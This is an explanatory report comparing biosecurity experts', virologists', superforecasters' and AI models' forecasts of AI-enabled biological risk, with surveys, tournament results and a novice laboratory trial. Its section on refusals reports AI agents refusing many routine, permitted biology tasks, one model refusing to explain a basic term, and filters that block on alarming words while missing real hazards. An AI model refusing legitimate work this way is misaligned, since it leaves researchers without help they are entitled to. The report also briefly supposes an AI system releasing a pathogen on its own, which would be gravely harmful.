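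The results are themes described with words such as "a few", "often" and "overwhelmingly", without counts, and not every interviewee answered every question. A view that "multiple" interviewees held could have had four supporters or fourteen. Nobody gave a probability, so these opinions can't be scored against later events as forecasts can.

Most of the virologists were not yet using AI routinely, and they commonly said they "should" be using it more. They were sceptical partly because chatbots had given them wrong or incomplete answers. They especially doubted that a chatbot could help a novice write a detailed experimental plan.

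These judgements of AI are now badly out of date. Within a year, o3 had outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described AI "co-scientists" that could meaningfully support top researchers, and models have improved a great deal since. Many interviewees said that the tools would get better and that their own opinions might change. Walsh and Gronvall therefore advise governments to decide how they will assess risks and benefits before they choose particular restrictions.

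### Wrong answers, lost skills and epidemics

Interviewees could discuss any AI tool, whether a chatbot or a specialised model such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They hoped specialised tools would improve understanding of how diseases spread, how viruses jump from animals to people, and how a molecule's structure determines what it does. They mostly wanted chatbots to save them time when working with large datasets, summarising papers and coding. Some also thought chatbots would help scientists who are not native English speakers write up their work.

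The risks they named were just as varied. Some mentioned research that others could misuse. Respondents also worried about faked data, plausible errors, and results that reviewers can't check because nobody can see how the model reached them. Others feared that the public would lose trust in science if people took AI output for proven fact. A few expected the next generation of scientists to lean on AI, understand less of the underlying science and become worse at troubleshooting. Biosecurity specialists worry that AI might give troubleshooting skills to people who never learned them, which could happen even if scientists' own skills decline.

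Scientists surveyed in 2026 use AI far more but have similar complaints. *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence (AI)?* (Microbiology Society, 2026) reports on a March survey with 63 responses. Of those who answered, 79% already used AI in their research and 73% expected it to have a positive effect on their work. Their main concerns included the loss of critical thinking and writing skills, and papers with fabricated data and invented references. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 600 scientists in many fields, nearly half of whom used AI every day. Respondents reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for ways to verify AI output.

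Because the two studies asked different questions, they can't show whether working biologists care less about catastrophe than biosecurity experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about epidemics, while Walsh and Gronvall asked about the risks of AI in the life sciences broadly. A biosecurity expert might well mention fabricated data if asked the broader question, and a virologist asked for the probability of an epidemic would presumably give one.

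### Why attacks are rare

When Walsh and Gronvall's virologists did discuss misuse, many doubted that AI would add much. They argued that nature is better than people at producing dangerous pathogens, and that scientists can't routinely make a pathogen worse, so they saw little reason to expect that AI could. They also struggled to explain why an attacker would bother with AI, since deadly biological agents already exist and someone put off by biology's unpredictability could do harm in another way.

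American life scientists had given much the same explanation 17 years earlier. Between August and October 2007, the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) emailed a questionnaire about dual-use research, which is legitimate research that someone could misuse, to 10,000 AAAS members in the life sciences. According to the Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009), 1,570 people completed it, a response rate of about 16%, or 20% counting partial answers.

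Three quarters of the respondents thought there had been few bioterrorist attacks because terrorists preferred other means. Respondents also cited a lack of equipment (51%), knowledge (46%) and access to dangerous agents (36%). Most (87%) said that the threat of punishment did not deter terrorists.

Their forecasts were still high, averaging a 51% chance of an act of bioterrorism somewhere in the world within five years, a 35% chance of one in the United States, and a 28% chance that dual-use research would help bring one about. The question set no minimum number of casualties, so a single poisoned letter might have counted. This probably explains much of the gap between the 51% and the 19.7% that Lugar's experts gave, on average, for a *major* biological attack within five years.

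Some respondents also answered carelessly, which isn't visible in the averages. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* shows that 50% was the most common answer to the first two questions, and that 100% was the second most common for an attack anywhere in the world. For the question on dual-use research, the median was 10%, about a third of the mean. Twenty-nine people rated an attack in the United States as more likely than an attack anywhere in the world, which is impossible.

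The committee behind the survey warned against generalising its results to American life scientists, and the data support that warning. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most tightly. The committee estimated that fewer than a tenth of US life scientists could legally work with them at the time. Some of the difference may come from respondents who counted past work or misunderstood the question, but people who already cared about biosecurity were probably also more likely to reply.

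In 2026, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity specialists with decades of laboratory experience about why biological attacks are rare, for the article *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. They said biological weapons are hard to make and also bad weapons, because an attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads. AI makes some of the steps easier, but it also helps people who want to use bombs, chemicals or cyberattacks. Olvera concludes that AI doesn't yet change an attacker's choice of weapon much. The article doesn't give the number of interviews or explain how Olvera chose the interviewees.

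This argument works well for attackers with limited aims, such as a group that wants publicity or a political concession. It works less well for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, because an epidemic can kill more people than a bomb. And even if attackers' preferences among weapons didn't change, AI could still increase the danger. If it doubled the number of people able to carry out every kind of attack, there would be twice as many biological attacks.

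The agreement between the three groups is also weaker evidence than it seems. Virologists know how hard it is to grow a virus, but they have no special knowledge of what terrorists want, and neither did the life scientists of 2007, though Olvera's interviewees may have. Olvera argues that the people who understand the risk best rarely write about it in public, and that the advocacy groups that do write about it have an incentive to dwell on the worst cases. That may be so, but laboratory scientists also have an incentive to play down the risk, since alarm about their field tends to bring restrictions on their work.

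Experience at the bench doesn't produce agreement on numbers. Two of the specialists who advised Olvera estimated how many Americans have the means to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND arrived at 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps two or three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network arrived at 40 to 70 in all. Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and made three cuts, keeping the tenth with a particular piece of specialist knowledge, the tenth of laboratories with the right equipment, and the one person in a hundred with long enough unsupervised access:

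400,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 40.

Multiplying like this treats knowledge and equipment as unrelated, but people with the specialist knowledge probably tend to work where the equipment is. If all of them did, the second cut would disappear and Montague's range would be 400 to 700, still far below Sharkey's. Most of the disagreement was about how difficult one technical stage is and whether anyone would notice a colleague using the laboratory at night.

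Practitioners often point to tacit knowledge as the barrier that AI can't remove, and Olvera devotes the second part of the series to it. New evidence suggests that it only partly explains why novices fail. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the transcripts of Active Site's trial with novices and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Better models can help with that problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the advice had become more accurate by 2026. But novices still have to practise for themselves, so practitioners may still be right that AI can't remove the rest of the barrier.

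Biosecurity experts outside the laboratory disagree with one another more openly. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked policymakers, grantmakers and researchers whether advances in AI had changed their priorities, and its *Anonymous answers* prints twelve replies. They apparently date from around the end of 2023, since one expert mentions the AI summit that Rishi Sunak hosted as British prime minister. One expert called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a threat. Another thought attackers would soon learn from models which questions to ask, the kind of knowledge this expert worried about most. A third said they had been hearing for twenty years that some new technology would turn everyone into a bioterrorist.

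Some of this disagreement arises because the experts have different kinds of AI in mind. The expert who dismissed ChatGPT was worried about biological design tools. DNA companies screen orders by comparing them with known pathogens, and a newly designed sequence might not resemble any. This expert wanted the US government to pay for better screening software. Two others also named synthesis screening as a priority, which is consistent with the Forecasting Research Institute panel's hopes for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools.

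### Rules, and who should write them

Walsh and Gronvall asked interviewees whether scientists should be barred from doing certain experiments on a computer, and almost all said no. Some reasoned that the danger comes from physical experiments, which existing safety and security rules already cover. Others couldn't see how anyone would regulate a person sitting at a computer. A few added conditions, for example that people who work on certain pathogens should expect no privacy, or that some computer experiments should be done only where access is restricted.

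The point about existing rules is persuasive for universities, where a scientist needs a safety committee's approval to test a computer's prediction. It hardly applies to someone who uses a published prediction in an unregulated laboratory. The policy that the US government had just issued, in May 2024, encouraged institutions to oversee computer research that could lead to tools for designing dangerous pathogens, but did not require them to.

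Walsh and Gronvall found overwhelming support for having experts in virology and AI help write the rules. Fewer interviewees mentioned national security experts, publishers or the public. Interviewees typically wanted experts involved in the drafting, not just invited to comment on a finished text. Many traced their concern about politics to the COVID-19 pandemic, when they felt that fear had led to calls for sweeping restrictions on their research. Interviewees often thought a single international policy was unachievable but were more hopeful about shared guidelines on what a policy should cover.

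This result is unsurprising given how the interviewees were recruited. Virologists had complained that a federal advisory board drew up its 2023 recommendations on risky research without enough expertise in their field, and people who publish on virology policy are the most likely to share that complaint. Gronvall co-wrote one of the articles that *Virologist Opinions* cites for it. Interviews with another group might have produced a different list of people to consult, though that doesn't make the demand unreasonable.

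The 2007 survey shows in more detail which controls life scientists would accept.

| Measure | Respondents in favour |
|---|---|
| Lead researchers assess their own work for possible misuse | 87% |
| Professional societies adopt codes of conduct | 82% |
| Institutions provide mandatory training | 55% |
| Tighter restrictions on access to certain agents | 47% |
| Certification of researchers who do dual-use work | 42% |
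| Classification of findings that could be misused | 28% |
| More federal oversight | 26% |
| Licences for common laboratory equipment | 21% |
| Limits on publishing findings that could be misused | 21% |

Respondents liked rules that scientists apply to themselves. Among government measures, they preferred controls on materials and people to controls on information. Those who did dual-use research were slightly more opposed to most restrictions. However, in a 2008 survey of 201 researchers at federally funded centres, cited by the National Academies, 93% agreed that the government should regulate select agents.

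It is harder to judge how well self-regulation would work. Two thirds of the respondents didn't know whether any professional society they belonged to had a code on dual-use research. Another 85 people said that the AAAS, which had sent them the questionnaire, had such a code, but it did not. But 15% said they had already changed their research because they feared misuse, most often by talking about their work less. Committee members had expected far fewer. In the press release *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009), committee chair Ronald Atlas said that these scientists might be acting responsibly, but that some might be overreacting, for example by excluding foreigners from their laboratories.

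### What would prove that AI can design a pathogen

In place of the question on AI evaluation, participants were asked what evidence would show that a model can design a novel pathogen. Many of the virologists first objected to the word "novel", which could describe a slight variant of a known virus or something with a function nobody has seen before. The government's policy used the term without specifying which.

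Everyone who answered wanted at least some laboratory data rather than computational results alone, although some said they might ask for less once there were confirmed examples. Biologists have good reason to insist on laboratory data, because computational predictions that look sound often fail in living systems.

But this standard of proof is hard to use for early warning. The most direct proof would be to build the pathogen, and interviewees saw serious risks and little or no benefit in doing that just to test a model. Walsh and Gronvall add that other countries might mistake such a test for weapons research. A government that waited for this proof would have to either build the pathogen itself or learn of the danger from someone else. Participants in RAND's Paris workshop wanted to tie safeguards to measurable warning signs for similar reasons, even though a virologist might say that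 a good test score proves nothing.

### When models refuse to answer

A safeguard that makes a model refuse questions restricts information, and the life scientists surveyed in 2007 liked that kind of control least. However, they were judging limits on their own publications, so their answers don't show what biologists think of chatbots today. As of December 2026, there appears to be no representative survey of biologists' views on refusals, other model safeguards, or trusted access, in which a company lets verified researchers ask questions that it blocks for everyone else.

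The Microbiology Society's survey has the most relevant respondents, but its published results don't cover any of these subjects. It asked about Britain's reliance on existing laws to govern AI, which 40% agreed with, 33% disagreed with and 27% were unsure about. Larger surveys cover all the sciences, and their results differ widely. In a June 2026 poll by the journal Nature, reported by BizPac Review, 48% of 1,907 scientists felt negative about AI and 30% felt positive. Yet in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Those respondents were academics who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, which explains much of their enthusiasm.

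The only evidence of what biologists think about model refusals is individual testimony, most of which expresses annoyance. Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer at American Wetware, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that "my daily experience is one of frustration". Boyle also co-authored the benchmark the article presents. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's post on bede.im, describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus refused to explain a basic term in sequence analysis in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Such accounts can't show how common the frustration is, because people who never encounter a refusal have no reason to write about it.

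Researchers have measured how often models refuse, though this doesn't show how biologists feel about the refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. The agents refused between 7% and 74% of these tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. The agents also received 46 tasks that concealed a real hazard, and nearly every system refused these less often than the routine ones. In most cases, the company's filter blocked the request before the model could reason about it, apparently in response to alarming words.

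Many of the routine tasks mention pathogens or toxins, so they are not typical of a biologist's week. On a broader set of harmless questions, *BioTIER* (2026) found that most of 52 models answered the large majority. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* also describes a category of questions that models should answer only for verified researchers. Biosecurity specialists chose that category, and the scientists who would have to apply for verification might draw the line elsewhere. How often scientists are refused also depends heavily on the model they use. In *RefusalBench*, which includes borderline questions, refusal rates for the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models.

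A scientist who meets a refusal can switch models. bede.im describes a small test in September 2026, in which the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several models about a method of preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered and Quick scored it 75%, while two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each scored 85%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The test had only one question and one judge, so the ranking means little. But if many biologists switch models when refused, strict filters on closed models would move legitimate research onto open-weight models. Biologists would then have a practical reason to oppose the ban on open weights that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was asked to assume.

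## How biosecurity experts and generalist forecasters differ

Biorisk experts and superforecasters differed widely in a 2022 tournament but gave similar answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study. In the tournament, experts put the chance that an engineered pathogen would wipe out humanity a hundred times higher than superforecasters did. Largely because of that result, these surveys are usually seen as showing alarmed experts and calm superforecasters. A good explanation of the gap also has to account for the similar answers in 2025.

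### The 2022 tournament

The institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity from nuclear weapons, AI, pathogens and other sources. Only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biorisk.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process meant to reward both accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Participants first forecast alone and explained their numbers. They later joined teams, debated the questions and agreed on a team forecast. Each team also wrote up the best case for its median, the case for higher and lower figures, and any remaining disagreements.

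Paying forecasters for accuracy works for questions that resolve within a year or two, but not for questions that resolve in 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, organisers therefore offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses rewarding people for predicting others' forecasts, which it calls reciprocal scoring. If a superforecaster predicts that the experts' median forecast will be 2% and it is 3%, the organisers can score that prediction within weeks.

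The method is meant to identify people who understand the arguments, but it rewards them for predicting what other careful thinkers will conclude, whether or not those conclusions are right. The participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have reasoned better or just known more about what the others believed.

Teams discussed how likely a pathogen was to kill more than 1% of humanity, but the institute kept the gravest questions, about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens, out of the main tournament. It worried about information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. A forecaster who thinks an engineered pathogen could kill everyone would naturally defend that forecast by explaining how it could happen. So participants answered these questions in surveys before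 and after the tournament, without giving reasons.

The precaution seems right, but it means that nobody recorded an argument on the biological questions where the groups disagreed most. Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, even with money on offer for persuading others, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime. But the teams never debated the gravest biological questions, so these results are not evidence that debate would fail on them.

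### A gap that opens at extinction

*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives these medians for events before 2100. A catastrophe means that at least 10% of people die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
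| Engineered pathogen causes a catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of people | 3.63% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
| Natural pathogen causes a catastrophe | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |

Experts and superforecasters seem to disagree moderately about whether an engineered pandemic will happen, and far more about whether humanity would survive it. The experts' medians imply that an outbreak that kills 1% of people has a 29% chance of killing 10%, while the superforecasters' medians imply 20%. For an outbreak that kills 10%, the implied chance of extinction is a third for the experts and about one in 80 for the superforecasters. These estimates are rough because they come from dividing medians, as does the fivefold figure from the 2025 study, and because the 1% questions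 come from a different stage than the others.

The experts' median is fragile because only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, compared with 73 superforecasters. With seven answers, the median is the fourth-highest. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold while the experts' rose slightly, so the gap had been closer to tenfold at the start. Half of the biorisk experts had dropped out by the end, so their median may have risen because experts became more worried or because the calmer ones left.

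### Where the experts were calmer

The superforecasters gave higher numbers than the experts for laboratory escapes as well as for natural catastrophes. They expected 0.68 laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people by 2050, while the experts expected 0.5. The experts expected more deliberate attacks that kill more than 1,000 people, 3.4 compared with the superforecasters' 2. But for attacks that kill more than 100,000, the median expert expected none, while the superforecasters expected 0.15 by states and 0.038 by other groups.

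The superforecasters' figures average about 0.7% a year over 28 years, more than twice the 0.3% that the median expert gave in 2025 for human-caused epidemics of that size. The comparison is crude because it adds medians and treats expected events as probabilities, but nothing here suggests that superforecasters are temperamentally inclined to give low estimates of risk.

The experts' forecast of zero is hard to reconcile with the 10.25% chance they gave of an engineered pathogen killing over 1% of humanity (about 80 million people). *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the tournament's forecasts into annual risks and finds that the experts' figure for engineered pathogens nearly doubles from the 2020s to 2030–2050, which counts against the explanation that they expected the danger to come after 2050. The institute suggests that respondents didn't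 connect their overall estimates with particular routes to disaster, or that the experts had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself. The forecasts may also come from different experts, since most of the biological questions were optional.

The biorisk experts expected 10.5 countries to be suspected of running bioweapons programmes by 2050, compared with the superforecasters' 7. But the superforecasters predicted that 30% of a panel of specialists would conclude that the United States had such a programme, compared with the experts' 8.5%. Both groups thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause a catastrophe or extinction.

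### Similar answers in 2025

In the 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the 22 superforecasters and 46 experts gave similar answers about the risk, when the AI capabilities would arrive, and the value of safeguards, but the groups were too small to establish close agreement. In the follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the baseline forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If answers in 2025 were equally spread out and roughly lognormal, the medians of 22 and 46 people would differ by more than a factor of three about four times in ten, even if superforecasters and experts in general held identical views. So the study can't rule out a threefold difference between the groups, but it would almost certainly have revealed a hundredfold one.

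Comparing biosecurity specialists with laboratory biologists in the same study is even harder, because most of the experts reported both kinds of expertise. The follow-up survey is better suited to this comparison, with 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each group forecast how many novices in a trial would complete three core laboratory tasks, before the trial's results were known.

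| Median forecast of novices' success | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between these. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences are noisy. The virologists and the superforecasters expected the models to raise the success rate by similar amounts, 10 and 8 percentage points respectively. They disagreed about how capable novices are without AI, and the people with the most laboratory experience rated them the most capable. The virologists Walsh and Gronvall interviewed were less optimistic about novices, and doubted that AI would add much to the risk partly because biology is so hard.

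### Testing the explanations

On the tournament's question about natural pathogens, superforecasters departed further from the historical rate than experts did. This does not fit the popular account that superforecasters stick to historical frequencies while experts think about how new technology changes the danger. The question is a good test of that account because the historical record is long. Teams most often started from an annual risk of 0.3% to 0.35% that a pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* arrives at a similar figure. The superforecasters' final median was 3.63%, about a sixth of the historical figure, and teams mostly justified such cuts by citing modern medicine.

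Forecasters counted no past cases for most questions about bioweapons, so the historical rate was zero. Yet the superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of people, slightly higher than their estimate for a natural pathogen. They were willing to forecast both above and below historical rates.

Superforecasters and experts both expected technology to add danger, but the experts expected it to add far more. In the annual figures from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk from engineered pathogens rises from 0.04% before 2030 to 0.06% in 2030–2050, then falls to 0.05%. The experts' estimate rises by 0.17 percentage points between the first two periods, more than eight times as much.

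Technical knowledge explains little of the gap between experts and superforecasters. If knowing biology made people more worried about epidemics, the gap should have been larger in 2025, when most of the experts reported laboratory expertise, but the experts that year agreed with the superforecasters. The 2022 panel had less laboratory knowledge, since its 14 biorisk experts included six people in health security, two in technology policy and only one synthetic biologist, and eight of the 14 were graduate students.

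Recruitment seems a more promising explanation for the difference. The institute found some of its 2022 experts through organisations that work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement takes such risks especially seriously. The biorisk experts' figure for extinction is also close to earlier estimates from the existential risk field. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a 2.05% chance of extinction by 2100, and Toby Ord published a 3.3% chance of existential catastrophe, a broader outcome, by 2120.

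Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biology and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement was probably about how fragile the world is rather than about viruses. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that a later project on AI risk found significant evidence for such differences in worldview.

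The experts gave lower figures than the superforecasters for natural catastrophes, laboratory escapes and the deadliest bioweapon attacks, which would be surprising if the institute had simply recruited worried people. The experts seem to have shared a narrower concern, that an engineered pathogen could end humanity.

This points to a simpler reason for the agreement in 2025. The institute asked that panel about 100,000 deaths, while the 2022 groups differed so widely on a question about the death of nearly everyone. The 2022 experts were not alarmed by smaller attacks either. Recruitment and severity both changed between the two studies, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but asking the 2025 panel about extinction would.

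The time horizon also changed, but it probably matters less. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be embarrassed by a correction. This would explain why participants who were strongly concerned about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. For natural pathogens that kill over 1% of people, however, the gap between experts and superforecasters didn't keep growing with the time horizon. The experts' median was twice the superforecasters' for 2030, three times for 2050, and 2.2 times for 2100.

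Part of the hundredfold gap may be error. Morris, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, writes that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but overweight it when asked to think about it. Experts who think about extinction for a living could therefore be overestimating the risk, while superforecasters could be underestimating it. Waiting won't reveal which group was right, because one view makes survival to 2100 99% likely and the other 99.99%. The two groups also performed about equally on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

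The groups may also have read the questions differently. An "engineered pathogen" could come from a terrorist, a careless laboratory or an AI system acting on its own. If the experts included pathogens made by AI systems acting on their own, their estimate of biological risk was partly a forecast about AI, the subject on which experts and superforecasters differed most. That would help explain why extinction stands out, but nobody can check this without the participants' written reasons.

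### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute added AI models as forecasters. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of forecasts by four leading models. The institute takes the models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources. The published forecast is the median of the four.

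AIRO's biorisk forecasts cover human-caused epidemics at several levels of harm and change as the dashboard updates. They are not directly comparable with the 0.3% from the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that an outcome can reach an AIRO threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage, and gives 100,000 deaths or $220 billion as an example. The follow-up survey required $1 trillion in damage if fewer than 100,000 people died. An outbreak that killed few people but closed borders for months could therefore count in AIRO but not in the survey, so a higher figure on the dashboard wouldn't necessarily mean a more pessimistic forecast.

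The launch figures for broader catastrophes can be compared with human forecasts. The table shows forecasts of an event, from any cause, that kills at least 10% of humanity.

| Forecasters | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AIRO's models, September 2026 | 8.5% | 19% |
| The institute's panel of AI experts, May–June 2026 | 4.2% | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | – | 9% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | – | 20% |

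The institute trusts the models mainly because one of them matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. But for 2100, the models' figure was about twice the superforecasters' and almost the same as the tournament experts'. Four years of news could explain some of this difference, but the AI experts had seen nearly all of the same news and still said 10%. The models' training text may also have raised their figure, if people who worry about catastrophe write about it more than people who don't.

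If so, the models are a poor independent check on human judgement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers to the same question. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the researchers' answers varied five times as much, from 0% to 70%. Newer models gave about the same figure as older ones, though more expensive models tended to give higher figures. This agreement suggests that even competing companies trained their models on much the same writing, so the models share the weakness of SaferAI's simulated experts.

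AIRO's four models at launch came from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their forecasts of the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. That median is the average of the middle two forecasts, so both must have been at least 4.5%. Opus 5 was therefore far below the other three models, which were fairly close together, even though Anthropic had also made one of them.

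Web searches make a model's forecasts depend more directly on the experts' forecasts. A model that looks for evidence on human-caused epidemics is likely to find the institute's own surveys, and if it then answers 0.3%, that answer doesn't independently confirm the experts' estimate. The institute could measure this effect by running the same questions with published forecasts removed from the search results. Until then, readers can partly check for it in the rationales and source lists, which can show when a model relied on a survey of the same experts whose judgement it is supposed to test.

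## How the forecasts compared with later results

Nobody can yet score a forecast about an epidemic in 2028, but people who made such forecasts also made predictions about AI that can now be checked, including when models would match the best virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and how much they would help beginners in a laboratory. Most respondents underestimated how well models would do on the test and overestimated how much they would help in the laboratory.

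### How soon models matched the virologists

In the 2025 study, respondents estimated when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Most thought this would not happen until after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, two months after the survey closed.

The survey found that experts linked this result to a much higher risk, which prompted the Forecasting Research Institute to work with SecureBio on a baselining study. Such a study measures how people do on a test so that researchers can compare a model's score with theirs. o3 matched the score of the best of five teams. This is a harder comparison than the usual one with individual specialists, because a team can pool its members' knowledge and the best of five teams will usually beat a typical one. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), an organisation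 that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 outscored 94% of individual virologists on questions in their own specialities.

If the teams took the test only after the survey, respondents had to guess both the model's score and the team's. Someone who knew how good o3 was could still have expected a team of top virologists to do far better, so some of the error may have come from misjudging the virologists rather than AI.

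A late median date doesn't rule out an early result. A respondent whose median was 2032 might still have given a 5% chance that a model would pass within months. Dozens of respondents misjudged the date of the same event, so this counts as one widely shared error. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models have probably reached a second threshold from the survey, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. If so, two of the thirteen scenarios have occurred, both of which involve answering written questions.

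The 2022 tournament is more evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate AI's test scores. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
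|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, and superforecasters more so. But both overestimated progress on climate technology, so they were not cautious about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.6 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

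### What happened in the laboratory

Active Site ran its trial with novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They got a goal for each task but no instructions on how to reach it, and the scientists who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

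The main measure was the share of participants who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The table compares the forecasts with the results.

| | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% (23 people) | 40% (31) |
| Biosecurity experts' median | 10% to 20% (8 to 15) | 20% to 40% (15 to 31) |
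| Superforecasters' median | 8% (6) | 16% (12) |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% (9) | 27% (21) |
| **Result** | **6.6% (5)** | **5.2% (4)** |

The ranges for the biosecurity experts follow from the medians that Parry and colleagues report for combined groups. For example, the internet-only median was 10% for superforecasters and biosecurity experts together, and 20% for biosecurity experts and virologists together. A combined median lies between the medians of its groups, so the biosecurity experts' own median must be between 10% and 20%.

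Like the forecasters, Hong and colleagues were optimistic, even though they had designed the tasks and run a pilot. When they first calculated how many participants they needed, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

Dropouts can't explain much of the error either. Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as failures. Leaving them out would raise the success rates to at most 7.8% and 6.3%.

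### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed all three tasks, which is enough to refute some forecasts but not others. Success was 0.79 times as common with AI as without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The median forecasts of 12% and 27% imply that AI would multiply success by

27 ÷ 12 = 2.25,

which is inside the interval. So the trial doesn't rule out the proportional benefit that forecasters expected.

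The result rules out the number of successes forecasters expected with AI. If each participant had a 27% chance of success, four or fewer successes among 77 would happen about once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that would happen only about 0.4% of the time. The 12% forecast for the internet-only group fits the result better, since five or fewer successes among 76 would happen about 9% of the time.

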